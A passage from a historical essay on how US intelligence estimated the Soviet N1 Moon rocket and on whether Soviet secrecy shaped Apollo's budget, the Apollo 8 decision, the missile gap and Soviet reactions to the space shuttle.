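The National Intelligence Estimates of January 1965, March 1967 and June 1969, and an April 1968 update to the 1967 estimate, show how the agencies' views changed. *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)*, in The Space Review, quotes the 1965 and 1967 estimates and the update. Encyclopedia Astronautica has a fuller text of the 1967 estimate, *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, with notes comparing it with what historians now know. The table gives payloads converted to tonnes.

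| | Thrust (million pounds) | Height | Payload to Earth orbit | Earliest Soviet landing | Likeliest Soviet landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | about 5 | – | – | 1968–69 not ruled out | later than Apollo |
| March 1967 | 8–16 | – | 91–136 t | mid-to-late 1969 | 1970–71 |
| Photographs from December 1967 | – | 102.1 m | – | – | – |
| April 1968 | – | – | – | late 1970 | 1972, or late 1971 |
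| June 1969 | 12–14 | – | about 136 t | late 1971 | 1972 or later |
| Now known | about 10 | 105.3 m | 95 t planned | – | no landing took place |

More photographs made the analysts more confident about the N1's thrust, but not more accurate. Their wide March 1967 range included the true figure, while their narrower June 1969 range did not. One of the best estimates was in a short overview for general readers inside the CIA. The Space Review's *Apollo's shadow* quotes the overview's October 1967 prediction of a thrust "in excess of 10 million pounds". Even the height estimates became less accurate, and the 1971 figure was 317 feet, or about 97 metres.

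Because the analysts overestimated the N1's thrust, they also overestimated its payload. They still thought the rocket was too weak to land anyone on the Moon in a single launch. Soviet spacecraft were heavy, so they expected the Soviets to launch two N1s and join the payloads in orbit. This reasoning was sensible, and some of Korolev's engineers agreed with it. Konstantin Feoktistov pointed out that the Americans had calculated that they needed 120 tonnes in Earth orbit, "and we were building everything heavier than the Americans". Korolev overruled his critics and planned to do it with one rocket, 95 tonnes and a single cosmonaut on the surface. The CIA had predicted what a careful programme would do, but the Soviet programme was short of money and time.

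An unsigned American report of 26 May 1969, which ended up in NASA's files, came closer to the truth. It included a drawing of the N1 that correctly showed two stages hidden beneath the rocket's outer covering. Its author also concluded that the Soviets would not need to join spacecraft in Earth orbit. Three weeks later, analysts wrote in the official estimate that the Soviets probably would. Historians do not know who wrote the May report or how the author knew about the hidden stages.

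The landing dates were the most impressive part of the CIA's estimates. In February 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered a first N1 launch that September and a landing by the end of 1968. General Kamanin wrote in his diary that the deadlines were "anything but realistic". Soviet engineers were working to a slower plan, with a landing in the third quarter of 1969 at the earliest. The CIA's earliest date was almost the same, mid-to-late 1969, but it thought a landing a year or two later was most likely. In the spring of 1968 Soviet planners expected to land in 1970 or 1971, while the CIA thought 1972 was most likely. Both times the CIA was rightly more pessimistic than the Soviet planners. Soviet officials had promises to keep to their superiors, while the CIA could see how much of the launch site was unfinished.

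The same evidence misled the analysts about what the Soviets were trying to do. In 1965 they judged that the Soviets probably did not intend to compete with Apollo's schedule, and they repeated this in 1967 and 1968. But Khrushchev had ordered a landing by 1968. Work at Complex J was going more slowly than at other Soviet launch sites, and the analysts could not see why a country would spend so much to finish second. The site was slow because Korolev was short of money and the chief designers were fighting each other. "And that's the kind of stuff you don't see," Stevens said. In a new estimate in June 1969, the analysts wrote that events had supported their earlier judgement. But the delays would have looked the same if the Soviets had been racing and losing.

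### The launch that nobody saw

Pesavento found that the President's Daily Brief of 3 January 1969, a secret morning report on world events, told Lyndon Johnson that the N1's first test could come within a few months. Journalists had heard something similar, and Newsweek's 24 February issue carried an article called "Countdown for Biggest Rocket Yet".

The rocket had flown three days before that date, reaching an altitude of 27 kilometres and coming down about 50 kilometres from the pad. Because the Earth is curved, a rocket 27 kilometres up is above the horizon only for places within about 590 kilometres. The listening posts in Turkey and Iran were more than a thousand kilometres away, so they could not detect it, and neither could the radar in Turkey. The interpreters had no reason to search the desert so far from the pads.

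The June estimate, four months later, stated that the rocket had not flown and that there was "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". The second statement was literally true, because the agencies had no such evidence, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the N1 was in good shape. The estimate also recorded that the four-stage Proton had failed in seven of eleven launches. The agencies could count those failures because many of the Protons had climbed high enough for radar and radio stations to follow them. The N1 had failed sooner after lift-off, which is partly why it seemed to be doing better than the Proton.

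The second N1 exploded at the pad on 3 July 1969, and this time there were clues within hours. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)* reports that earthquake sensors around the Soviet Union recorded a large explosion at Tyuratam, and that intercepted messages may also have pointed to an accident. Dino Brugioni, a senior official at the interpretation centre, later said that an American weather satellite had also photographed the blast, but no declassified document mentions this.

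Photographs of the damage took longer to arrive. A CORONA satellite passed over on 3 August, and in the middle of the month a photo interpreter named Jack Rooney put the film under his microscope and shouted. The film showed a vast dark smudge where the first pad had been. The explosion had knocked down one of the lightning towers and blown away the metal grilles over the flame trenches. Brugioni had briefing boards rushed to the officials who informed the president and the defence secretary. By then, the Apollo 11 astronauts had been home for about three weeks. American and British news outlets reported the disaster in November.

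After finding the ruined pad, the interpreters searched further out and spotted the wreckage of another rocket, but they could not tell when it had crashed. In 1971 the agencies still believed that the Soviets had planned a launch for 22 February 1969 and then cancelled it. The British may have known that the launch had gone ahead. An article in The Space Review on the declassified reports repeats historians' claims that British intelligence recorded it. Stevens doubted this because he thought the British would have enjoyed telling the Americans about something they had missed, though he allowed that they might have had another source.

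A new kind of satellite soon made such a miss unlikely. When the third N1 flew in June 1971, an American early-warning satellite, which detected the heat of rocket engines, tracked it for 165 seconds. According to the resulting report, which Pesavento quotes, the rocket veered off course after about 55 seconds, climbed to about 17 kilometres and hit the ground some 17 kilometres from the pad. The agencies also detected the fourth launch, in November 1972, and recorded its time to the minute. They did not know what Soviet leaders had concluded from these failures. In their 1973 estimate, a year before Glushko cancelled the N1, they still thought the Soviets would try to land on the Moon, possibly by the end of the decade.

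### Scale, pace, purpose and failure

The scale of the programme was the easiest of these four things to see. The buildings stayed in place for years, so if clouds spoiled one photograph, a later satellite could take another. Analysts could also compare them with Apollo's. By the end of 1964, they knew that Complex J was for something much bigger than any existing Soviet rocket.

Analysts compared photographs taken months apart to see how fast the work was going, and they had reason to think that it could not suddenly speed up. In September 1965, the CIA's director of scientific intelligence judged that extra money could do little to hasten so large a rocket within the next few years. He gave this view in an internal memorandum prompted by NASA's administrator, James Webb, *Response to Mr. Webb's Request for Views on Soviet Manned Lunar Landing* (1965). The analysts still forecast the first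 launch too early, by two years in the study of October 1965 and by about eight months in the estimate of March 1967, which suggested mid-1968. Both times they allowed too little for the delays that kept occurring.

American analysts had trouble detecting N1 launch failures in February 1969 but could do so easily by 1971. At first, detection depended largely on where the rocket fell. An explosion at the pad left damage that a satellite could photograph a month later, while one over the desert left scattered metal that nobody was looking for. Better instruments solved the problem by detecting the heat of a burning rocket from space.

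The N1's purpose was the hardest thing to determine, and better cameras would not have helped. When the barracks went up in 1963, the rocket was meant mainly for space stations. Khrushchev's decree of August 1964 changed its main mission to a Moon landing, but the same pads and assembly building would serve for either, so the photographs could not show the change. According to the CIA's *Conclusions Reached by Space Intelligence Panel*, an undated paper from the period, visible Soviet activity was equally consistent with a race to the Moon and a large space station. If the Soviets were racing, the panel thought, they were between zero and eighteen months behind.

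By October 1967 the CIA's analysts considered a Moon landing the N1's most likely purpose, largely because nothing else seemed to need such a big rocket so soon. The Space Review dates the definitive proof to Soviet tests of a lunar lander in Earth orbit in 1969, but those tests began in November 1970, and the CIA listed them as "Maneuvering Engine Tests". The other main explanation, that the N1 was meant to launch a space station, lasted until April 1971, when the Soviet Union launched its first station, Salyut 1, on a Proton. In July, by which time six Americans had walked on the Moon, the agencies reported that they had no evidence of any plan to use the N1 for a station.

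## Whether Soviet secrecy changed Apollo's budget and schedule

American officials knew least about Soviet plans for the Moon between 1961 and 1964, when NASA's budget was growing fastest. By the time a satellite photographed the N1 in December 1967, Congress had cut the budget three years running. Spending seems to have risen because officials knew little about Soviet plans and fallen because they learned more. The table shows how much money Congress gave NASA and what officials knew when Congress was deciding. The government's financial year then ran from July to June, so the 1964 financial year began in July 1963.

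| Financial year | NASA's budget ($ billion) | What officials knew about the Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.8 | Gagarin had flown; no evidence of a landing programme |
| 1963 | 3.7 | Still no evidence |
| 1964 | 5.1 | Soviet officials said they had no current plan to land |
| 1965 | 5.3 | A huge launch site was going up, for an unknown purpose |
| 1966 | 5.2 | Any landing would probably come after Apollo's |
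| 1967 | 5.0 | The rocket might be more powerful than the Saturn V |
| 1968 | 4.6 | A Moon landing was the rocket's likeliest purpose |
| 1969 | 4.0 | The rocket had stood on its pad |

Much of this rise and fall would have happened anyway, because NASA had to build its factories, test stands and launch site first, and only once. In September 1963 NASA's head, James Webb, told Kennedy that he needed enough money in 1964 and 1965 "to get over the hump", after which spending would drop (transcript published by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, 2011). We therefore cannot tell from the totals whether Soviet secrecy made a difference. It is more useful to look at four episodes in which Soviet plans came up while Americans were arguing about Apollo's money or dates.

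### The Soviet denial of 1963

In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, just back from a tour of Soviet space facilities, wrote to NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told Lovell that the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed Moon landing, "at least for the time being". As The Space Review points out, this was true, since Khrushchev had put Korolev off only the month before. The letter caused a stir at NASA and led to the newspaper complaints that the agency was racing itself.

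Apollo already faced criticism. Former president Dwight Eisenhower called the project "nuts", and some Republicans in Congress suggested a slower programme. Reader's Digest argued that the real danger was Soviet military activity in orbit. Most scientists seemed to doubt the whole idea, according to *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch site. Kennedy had asked Congress for $5.7 billion for the 1964 financial year, but by September a House committee had approved only $5.2 billion, and NASA expected to lose another $100 million.

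*The President's News Conference* (1963), from the American Presidency Project, records a reporter asking Kennedy on 17 July whether he would carry on if the Russians dropped out. Kennedy replied that nobody knew what they planned, and that "what we are interested in is what their capabilities are". He added that the newspapers' prediction might turn out to be wrong a year later. Khrushchev signed the decree ordering a Moon landing on 3 August 1964, just over a year after Kennedy spoke.

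In private Kennedy was less sure. In August he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that all-out competition might be easier to avoid if each country knew the other's plans. On 18 September he complained to Webb that it would be a lot better "if we knew whether they were going to the Moon and when". He worried that putting a man on the Moon looked like a stunt, and that he would have to defend it in an election year with no American flight to show for it. He thought a "tremendous feat" by the Russians would bring back public interest. Without one, he wanted to find a military use for Apollo.

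Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to giving up Apollo. John Logsdon listened to the recording of the September meeting several times for The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011), and concluded that Kennedy was looking for a way to protect Apollo from its critics. At the end of the meeting Kennedy told Webb, "We've got to hold this thing." Dwayne Day thinks Kennedy might have backed out, and repeats this in The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* (2026). He also doubts that Kennedy would have wavered at all with clear evidence of a Soviet programme. That may be so, but the Soviets had no landing programme in the summer of 1963, so there was no such evidence to find. If Kennedy had instead known for certain that the Russians were not going, he would have found Apollo harder to defend.

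Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that Khrushchev's own statement on 26 October had given Apollo's opponents new ammunition, according to *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Olin Teague, a Democrat on the House space committee, suspected that Khrushchev was trying to make Americans drop their guard.

Kennedy agreed with Teague that the statement was no reason to stop. According to the American Presidency Project transcript of his 31 October news conference, he said, "I would not make any bets at all upon Soviet intentions," and that the country's practice was to "wait for deeds, unless we have a system of verification". He noted that some of the people now taking Khrushchev at his word had opposed that year's treaty banning most nuclear tests, even though the United States could check Soviet compliance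 with it. There was no such way to check a promise not to go to the Moon.

Khrushchev's words had little effect on the budget. The House had approved $5.1 billion before he spoke, and Congress settled on that figure. Lovell's letter came early enough to have contributed to the $600 million cut, but Eisenhower and *The New York Times* had been complaining before anyone had read it. Kennedy and Webb both expected a cut of about that size to delay the landing by at least a year.

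Of the four episodes, this one best supports the idea that uncertainty kept American spending up. If officials had been able to confirm what Keldysh said, those who wanted a slower and cheaper Apollo would have had a much stronger case. Two senior Soviet figures had volunteered the information, but Americans could not use it, because a government that routinely hid its space programme might be lying, or might change its mind without telling anyone, as Khrushchev did in August 1964.

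Kennedy was assassinated three weeks after the news conference. Eight days later, senior officials met to finish a review of the space programme that he had ordered, and decided to keep Apollo on its existing course. Logsdon thinks that Apollo had become a memorial to Kennedy and that this largely ended the political attacks on it.

### Two drafts that the CIA never issued

In 1963 the CIA's official view was that the Soviets were probably racing the Americans to the Moon. That April Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that approved the agency's most important estimates, wrote a memorandum on the question for the CIA's director. Its summary, published by The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, mentions three robotic Soviet launches towards the Moon that year. Kent's board admitted that it had no evidence of a crewed landing programme, but saw no reason to change its earlier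 estimate that the chances were "better than even" that the Soviets would try to land before the Americans or close behind them.

That summer Sayre Stevens, the analyst who later blamed himself for expecting the Soviets to copy NASA, went through the photographs, signals, journals and public statements and drafted a report. He concluded that there was no evidence of a Soviet landing programme. His superiors reviewed the draft but did not publish it. He drafted another report in 1964. By then the Soviets were building something enormous at Complex J, but without hurry, and Stevens argued that a space station was a better explanation than a race to the Moon. His superiors did not publish this draft either.

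Stevens remembered that Albert Wheelon, who had recently taken charge of the CIA's science and technology directorate, rejected both reports. He suspected that Wheelon was protecting Apollo. Webb had been telling people that the Russians were now racing, and after Kennedy's death the new administration was debating whether to continue the programme. But Stevens admitted to Day nearly forty years later that his case was weak and that the second version was no more conclusive than the first. He sympathised with superiors who wanted hard facts before making "a pretty important judgement".

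Wheelon did not remember getting involved. He said he was busy with satellites and a spy plane at the time, and that he would not have hesitated to undercut Webb, since he was already fighting the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who was far more powerful. If he did step in, he said, it would have been out of caution, because a finding that the Soviets had no programme would reach Congress and the newspapers: "Let's be damn sure, because it really matters."

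No document seems to settle which of them was right, and both were speaking from memory. Both men did believe that a CIA report finding no Soviet programme would have hurt Apollo. Wheelon's caution also applied in only one direction. The CIA was willing to say that a race was more likely than not while admitting it had no evidence for one, but it wanted firm evidence before saying the opposite. This was arguably reasonable, because overlooking a real race would have been the more embarrassing mistake. Still, as long as the CIA had no evidence either way, its official estimate helped those who wanted to spend more.

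Stevens was right in 1963 and remained right until Khrushchev signed the decree in August 1964. Publishing his finding would probably have had a modest effect. Kennedy already knew the evidence was missing, and was telling reporters that he had "no idea" whether the Russians would race. The finding would have been more useful to Apollo's opponents in Congress, who could have quoted the CIA instead of Khrushchev.

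### Webb's Giant

Webb held some of the highest security clearances in the government, and the CIA briefed him regularly. In May 1964 he said in public that there was "some evidence" of a larger Soviet rocket, and by October he spoke of "increasing evidence". Then he dropped the subject for more than two years. The Space Review's *Webb's Giant* (2004) explains that he had no need to bring it up because NASA's budget was at its peak and the agency was clearly ahead. When newspapers reported the rocket in September 1966, Webb was touring Europe. He flew home early from Bonn and told President Johnson he thought it unwise to face the European press on the question.

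Webb changed his approach in 1967. A fire had killed three astronauts during a launch-pad test that January, and Congress was examining NASA's budget more closely. In July Webb told a Senate subcommittee that the Soviets were preparing a booster "larger than the Saturn V", which would make them appear to be ahead for several years. He added that NASA's workforce was shrinking by 5,000 people a month while the Soviet workforce was growing. In February 1968 he told a House committee to expect a Soviet booster with more than ten million pounds of thrust, which was roughly correct.

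Some journalists did not believe Webb. They called the rocket "Webb's Giant" or "the James E. Webb Memorial Rocket", since nobody else would talk about it and, as far as they knew, nobody had seen it. Webb had seen it in satellite photographs, but the government would not admit that the satellites existed, so American secrecy made it harder to prove what the Soviets were hiding. In September 1968 Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V, asked the CIA what he could say about the rocket in an upcoming radio appearance. According to The Space Review's *Mouth wide shut*, David Brandwein, who ran the agency's centre for analysing foreign missiles and spacecraft, told him that the information was still highly classified, though he could repeat what Webb had already told Congress.

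Day calls the N1 Webb's "ultimate insurance policy" against cancellation, and thinks that while the rocket kept appearing on the pad, nobody was going to stop Apollo or slow it down much. But Congress still cut NASA's budget, to $4.6 billion for 1968, after Webb testified to the Senate, and to $4 billion for 1969, after he testified to the House. His warnings may still have helped, since the budget was already in trouble when he made them and might have fallen further without them. However, Day finds no sign that Johnson or Congress ever considered cancelling Apollo, so it is hard to credit the N1 with saving it. By 1967 the programme was past its most expensive years and was a dead president's promise, and either fact might have been enough to protect it.

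Webb's warnings were accurate, but they were more about the N1's size than when it would fly. CIA analysts had told him the Soviets were unlikely to land first. The analysts did not know that the N1 could lift less than the Saturn V despite its greater thrust, or how far behind the Soviet lander was. A senator who knew all the facts in 1968 would have been less alarmed by the N1.

In a doctoral thesis on American views of the Soviet space programme, Ellis argues that secrecy hid the programme's duplication and infighting, so Americans imagined the Soviets were frantically determined to overtake them. This describes the public and Congress better than the CIA, whose analysts could not understand why the Soviets were taking so long. By the later 1960s, fear of the N1 was greatest among people who had not read the intelligence estimates.

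### Why Apollo 8 went to the Moon

NASA planned to test the lunar module (the landing craft) in Earth orbit on the second crewed Apollo flight. In August 1968 it decided to send that flight around the Moon without a lunar module. No crew had yet flown the redesigned Apollo capsule, and the most recent Saturn V had shaken violently and lost two engines on the way up. If fear of the Soviets ever hurried Apollo, it most likely did so in this decision.

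Air & Space Magazine's *To Boldly Go* follows the decision day by day, using the notes of George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft. In April Low began to think about a flight to lunar orbit and wrote to his superiors about it. On 7 August, after learning that the lunar module's test might slip to March 1969, he asked Chris Kraft, the director of flight operations, whether the next Saturn V could send a crew to the Moon. Two days later he put the idea to a dozen Apollo managers in von Braun's office in Alabama, and they liked it. At a meeting in Washington on 14 August, Deke Slayton, who chose the crews, said it was the only chance of getting to the Moon before the end of 1969. Webb, who was at a conference in Vienna, was shaken by the proposal but agreed to it on the condition that Apollo 7 first flew successfully around the Earth, which it did in October.

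Frank Borman, who commanded the flight, remembered it differently in his 1988 autobiography. He wrote that Slayton asked him to close the office door, then told him that the CIA had just heard of Soviet plans to fly past the Moon before the end of the year and that NASA therefore wanted to change the mission.

Day disputes this account in The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)*. Borman was writing twenty years later about something he had heard second-hand. Slayton spent a page and a half of his own memoir on the decision, explained it entirely by the schedule and never mentioned the Russians. Borman also wrote that the Soviet Zond 5 went into orbit around the Moon, when it only flew past. Slayton made an error too, dating the conversation to "Sunday the twelfth" when 12 August 1968 was a Monday. However, Day's argument that Slayton was not one of the main decision-makers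 seems too strong. According to Low's notes, Slayton was at the small meeting in Houston on the morning of 9 August where the idea first won support, so he would have heard any talk of the CIA there.

The CIA did claim credit at the time. In October 1968 Carl Duckett, Wheelon's successor, wrote that the likely flight of Apollo 8 to the Moon was a "result of the direct intelligence support" that Brandwein's centre had given NASA. He said much the same to colleagues at a morning meeting later that month. The memo became public only in 2003, and researchers overlooked it for some time afterwards, according to Day's *Chasing shadows*.

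Duckett's evidence is better than Borman's in that he wrote within weeks of the decision. But he was listing his own department's achievements, and he could not have known everything that NASA's managers had weighed. In the only relevant CIA forecast that has come to light, from April 1968, analysts judged that a crewed Soviet flight around the Moon was unlikely before the second half of that year and more probable in 1969. Day acknowledges that the agency may have learned something more alarming in June or July.

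Low's diary does not mention the Soviet flights, and neither do NASA's official records of the decision. Day points out that Low had no need to omit them for secrecy, since newspapers had covered Zond 4 in March. Still, the lack of any mention is weaker evidence against Soviet influence than it seems, because Low did not keep all his records. He had his assistant destroy his April memo about lunar orbit after it was read. Air & Space Magazine also states, without quoting his notes, that competition with the Soviets was on his mind.

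The order of events is more convincing. NASA staff first suggested in 1967 that a crew fly to the Moon without a lander, to recover time lost after the fire. Low raised the idea with Kraft once he knew the lander would be late. The alternative, a high Earth orbit, would have tested the rocket and capsule but taught NASA little about navigating to the Moon. On this evidence, the delay explains the decision by itself. Intelligence may still have made it easier for Webb to agree, since he was the one the CIA briefed and he needed persuading.

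NASA's *50 Years Ago, On the Way to the Moon…* (2018) suggests that managers probably also considered Zond 6, which left for the Moon on 10 November, two days before NASA announced Apollo 8's new destination. The plan was already three months old by then, so Zond 6 can only have confirmed it. On the spacecraft's return, the cabin lost air and the capsule crashed, but the Soviets announced a success, and American officials worried that cosmonauts would be on the next flight. In this case concealment did make a rival look closer than it was, but too late to change the schedule.

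Even if Borman remembered correctly, NASA hurried because it had learned that the Soviets wanted to fly cosmonauts around the Moon that winter. NASA did not know how badly the Soviet tests were going, but knowing this would not have made the lunar module ready any sooner.

The Apollo 8 astronauts thought that they might have only a one-in-three chance of a fully successful mission. They had no lunar module, which the Apollo 13 crew used to survive after an explosion crippled their spacecraft in 1970. NASA took on danger to save time, which counts as racing, but by August 1968 its managers were racing to meet a deadline that Kennedy had set in 1961, before the Soviets had a landing programme.

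### Whether intelligence hurried NASA or steadied it

Day concludes in The Space Review that NASA's files contain no evidence that intelligence about the Soviets sped up Apollo. He thinks it did reassure NASA's leaders that they would win, so they did not have to cut corners they might otherwise have cut. He also thinks it persuaded presidents and Congress not to abandon the programme, because the Soviets were clearly still trying. He compares this with the missile gap, where satellite photographs kept the United States from building missiles against a Soviet force that did not exist.

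An exchange in 1965 supports him on the schedule. That September, Webb asked the CIA how likely the Soviets were to compete with Apollo for the first landing, and what would follow if they did. Kent drafted a long reply, which said that the Soviets might speed up if they saw Apollo slipping. Somebody added by hand that they also might not. The CIA decided to give the question to a new panel before replying. According to The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*, NASA told the CIA that it did not need an answer straight away, and no version of Kent's reply was ever sent. If NASA had been setting its launch dates by Soviet progress, it would probably have wanted an answer sooner.

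His claim about cutting corners is harder to test, because nobody can identify a risk that NASA would have taken and didn't. NASA's deadline remained even when the CIA's estimates of Soviet progress were reassuring. The fire of January 1967 came two years after the CIA had judged that the Soviets were probably not competing with Apollo's schedule, and Apollo 8 flew when the CIA thought a Soviet landing was at least two years away.

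James Oberg took the opposite view in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1990. He wrote that satellite photographs of N1s at the launch pad "led to a NASA decision to accelerate the Apollo schedule", and that this resulted in Apollo 8. He cited no document, and the N1 is an odd reason for the decision, since a flight around the Moon could beat only Zond.

Oberg is more persuasive about the mood among the astronauts. His *The Moon Race Cover-Up* (Reason, 1979) describes the cosmonaut Pavel Belyayev telling the American astronauts Michael Collins and David Scott at the Paris Air Show that he expected to fly around the Moon before long. American astronauts had good reason to believe they were in a race, and Borman would naturally have remembered his orders as part of it, but Low's notes are better evidence of why the managers gave those orders.

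### Secrecy, disclosure and the money

Public Soviet actions did more for Apollo's budget than either Soviet secrecy or American disclosures. Gagarin's flight got the programme started, and in 1963 Kennedy was almost hoping for another Soviet triumph to keep it going. After that, his death probably did more to sustain the programme than anything the CIA found at Tyuratam.

Secrecy helped Apollo most in 1963. The Soviet Union had no Moon landing programme then, but Americans could not be sure of that, so Kennedy could argue for carrying on. The extra spending that resulted cannot be measured. It was probably less than the difference between Kennedy's budget request and the cost of a programme stretched over a few more years, because he also wanted American leadership in space for its own sake.

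From August 1964 secrecy probably had the opposite effect. The Soviets now had a Moon programme, and hiding it deprived Webb of his best argument for funding. If Khrushchev had announced his decree, or if Soviet television had shown the N1 on its pad in 1968, no reporter would have joked about "Webb's Giant", and Congress would have found it harder to cut the budget each year. Webb's disclosures were a poor substitute because he could not prove that the rocket existed.

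The doubters got no confirmation from an American official until 1976, when a CIA briefer acknowledged that several of the giant rockets had been lost in tests. By then, as Reason observed in 1979, the story that there had never been a race suited both the American left, which took it as proof that Apollo had wasted money, and the right, which took it as proof that Soviet engineers could not compete.

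## The missile gap and the Soviet space shuttle

Soviet secrecy seems to have changed Apollo's budget only modestly. Misjudging a rival did more to drive spending in two other Cold War programmes. Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, although it had hardly any. In the 1970s Soviet leaders came to see NASA's space shuttle as a military threat and spent billions of rubles on a shuttle of their own, called Buran.

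### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

In August 1957 the Soviet Union began test-firing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A year later American analysts had detected at least four firings, but they had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missile. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, a 1958 estimate published by the State Department, the analysts expected the first ten missiles in 1959 and thought the Soviets could have 100 ready in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They said in a footnote that they had picked the two larger figures arbitrarily to show how much the Soviets could produce and deploy, so these figures were not forecasts.

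On 14 August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate of a coming "gap", quoting a general who thought it would "place us in a position of great peril". Kennedy expected 1960 to 1964 to be the worst years, and he made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

By August 1960 the agencies still could not identify any operational launch sites. According to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, that year's estimate, also published by the State Department, they tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer changed too much with the assumptions. Instead they sketched three possible Soviet programmes, and most agencies picked the one they thought most likely. The Air Force chose the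 largest, arguing that Soviet leaders would want military superiority and not just the ability to deter an attack. The director of the CIA chose the middle programme, and the Army and Navy the smallest. The Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were ignoring "negative indications", meaning the places where they had looked for missiles and found none.

Each choice also suited the agency that made it. The Air Force would operate the new American ICBMs, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money.

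The table shows how the estimates fell. The 1960 forecasts for 1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, May 1961 | 50–100 | 200–400 (a year later, in mid-1964) |
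| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| All other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The September figures followed a year of photographs from the CORONA satellites. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department, the agencies reported that they had found three ICBM sites under construction and that many suspected sites were empty. They thought they had good coverage of just over half the territory where missiles were most likely to be, so the upper figure of 25 allowed for missiles they might have missed.

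It was still too high. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Soviet rocket forces could at most have fired once at New York, Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles that autumn. The first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the leadership had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller one, which the agencies did not expect to be ready until late 1962. The Soviets did have 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Khrushchev could therefore credibly threaten Paris or London, but his threats to the United States were largely bluff.

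The Air Force did not accept the new figure. It argued, among other things, that aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability" (State Department's fuller text of the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961). By that reasoning, Khrushchev's bluffs were evidence of a larger missile force.

In The Space Review, Dwayne Day concludes that CORONA proved the CIA right about the missile gap and the Air Force wrong. That overstates the CIA's accuracy, because its forecast of Soviet missiles for 1961 was six times the top of the range that the intelligence agencies adopted that September. The Army and Navy forecasts were much closer.

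### How much of the American build-up the gap explains

American officials stopped believing in the missile gap before most of the drop in the estimates. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, realised in February or March 1961 that the idea was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". The United States was ahead on every measure they tried. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House.

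On 28 March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for money to build Polaris missile submarines faster and to expand production of the Minuteman, a new ICBM. In October he let Gilpatric announce the American lead in a speech that listed 600 bombers, six Polaris submarines and dozens of ICBMs. Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin boasts", according to Realtime1960s, a website that retells the decade's news. The first Minutemen went on alert a year later, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them.

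The American build-up did not shrink when officials learned the real Soviet numbers, which suggests that ignorance of those numbers was not its main cause. Eisenhower's officials had seen the alarming forecasts too, but thought that American bombers could already "destroy everything", as one of them told Time for *What About the Missile Gap?*. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, written after McNamara's remark, argued that a country that would never strike first needed enough weapons to survive an attack and hit back, however many missiles the other side had. Air Force supporters wanted enough to destroy the enemy's forces as well as its cities. The choice between these strategies affected the size of the American force at least as much as any estimate of Soviet strength.

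The estimates still mattered, because the satellites could count launchers in 1961 but not in 1967. In September 1961 the agencies declined to forecast beyond mid-1963, though they thought the Soviets could then add 100 or even 150 launchers a year. Starting from the agencies' upper figure, a cautious planner could have calculated

125 + 4 × 150 = 725

Compared with the figure for Soviet launchers by mid-1967, 1,000 Minutemen look less excessive than they do beside the handful of missiles the Soviets had when the planning began. The agencies expected to see new launch sites going up, and each took 18 months to two years to build, so the United States could have waited for evidence before ordering more missiles. But waiting would have been uncomfortable for a president who had campaigned on the gap.

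The missile gap probably affected the speed of the build-up more than its final size, though it also put pressure on politicians to approve a large force. Day thinks CORONA prevented a far bigger programme. According to the military history writer Gresham, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minutemen, ten times as many as the country built. Kennedy might well have refused to pay for that many even without CORONA's photographs, but they made it easier for him to refuse.

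### A shuttle that made no economic sense

President Nixon approved the space shuttle in 1972. Unlike Soviet missiles, it was a public project, and NASA published its size, cost and planned flights. NASA promised that a reusable spacecraft making sixty flights a year would cut the cost of reaching orbit tenfold.

Yuri Mozzhorin's institute, TsNIIMash, which did much of the Soviet Union's space planning, checked the figures for the American shuttle and calculated that it would save no money. Mozzhorin also could not see what it would carry. According to his later account in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the United States had been launching less than 150 tons a year and returning none, but now planned to launch 1,770 tons a year and bring back 820. He concluded that the shuttle "clearly had a focused military goal". His researchers guessed that it would take experimental laser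 weapons into orbit for testing and return them to Earth for adjustment.

Mozzhorin had proposed the scientific cover story for the Soviet circumlunar flights in 1969, so he may have found it natural to suspect NASA of using one too.

He was right about the economics. The shuttle flew about 135 times in thirty years, fewer than five flights a year, and never became cheap. NASA had persuaded both itself and the White House that its forecasts were achievable, and was not using them to hide a military plan.

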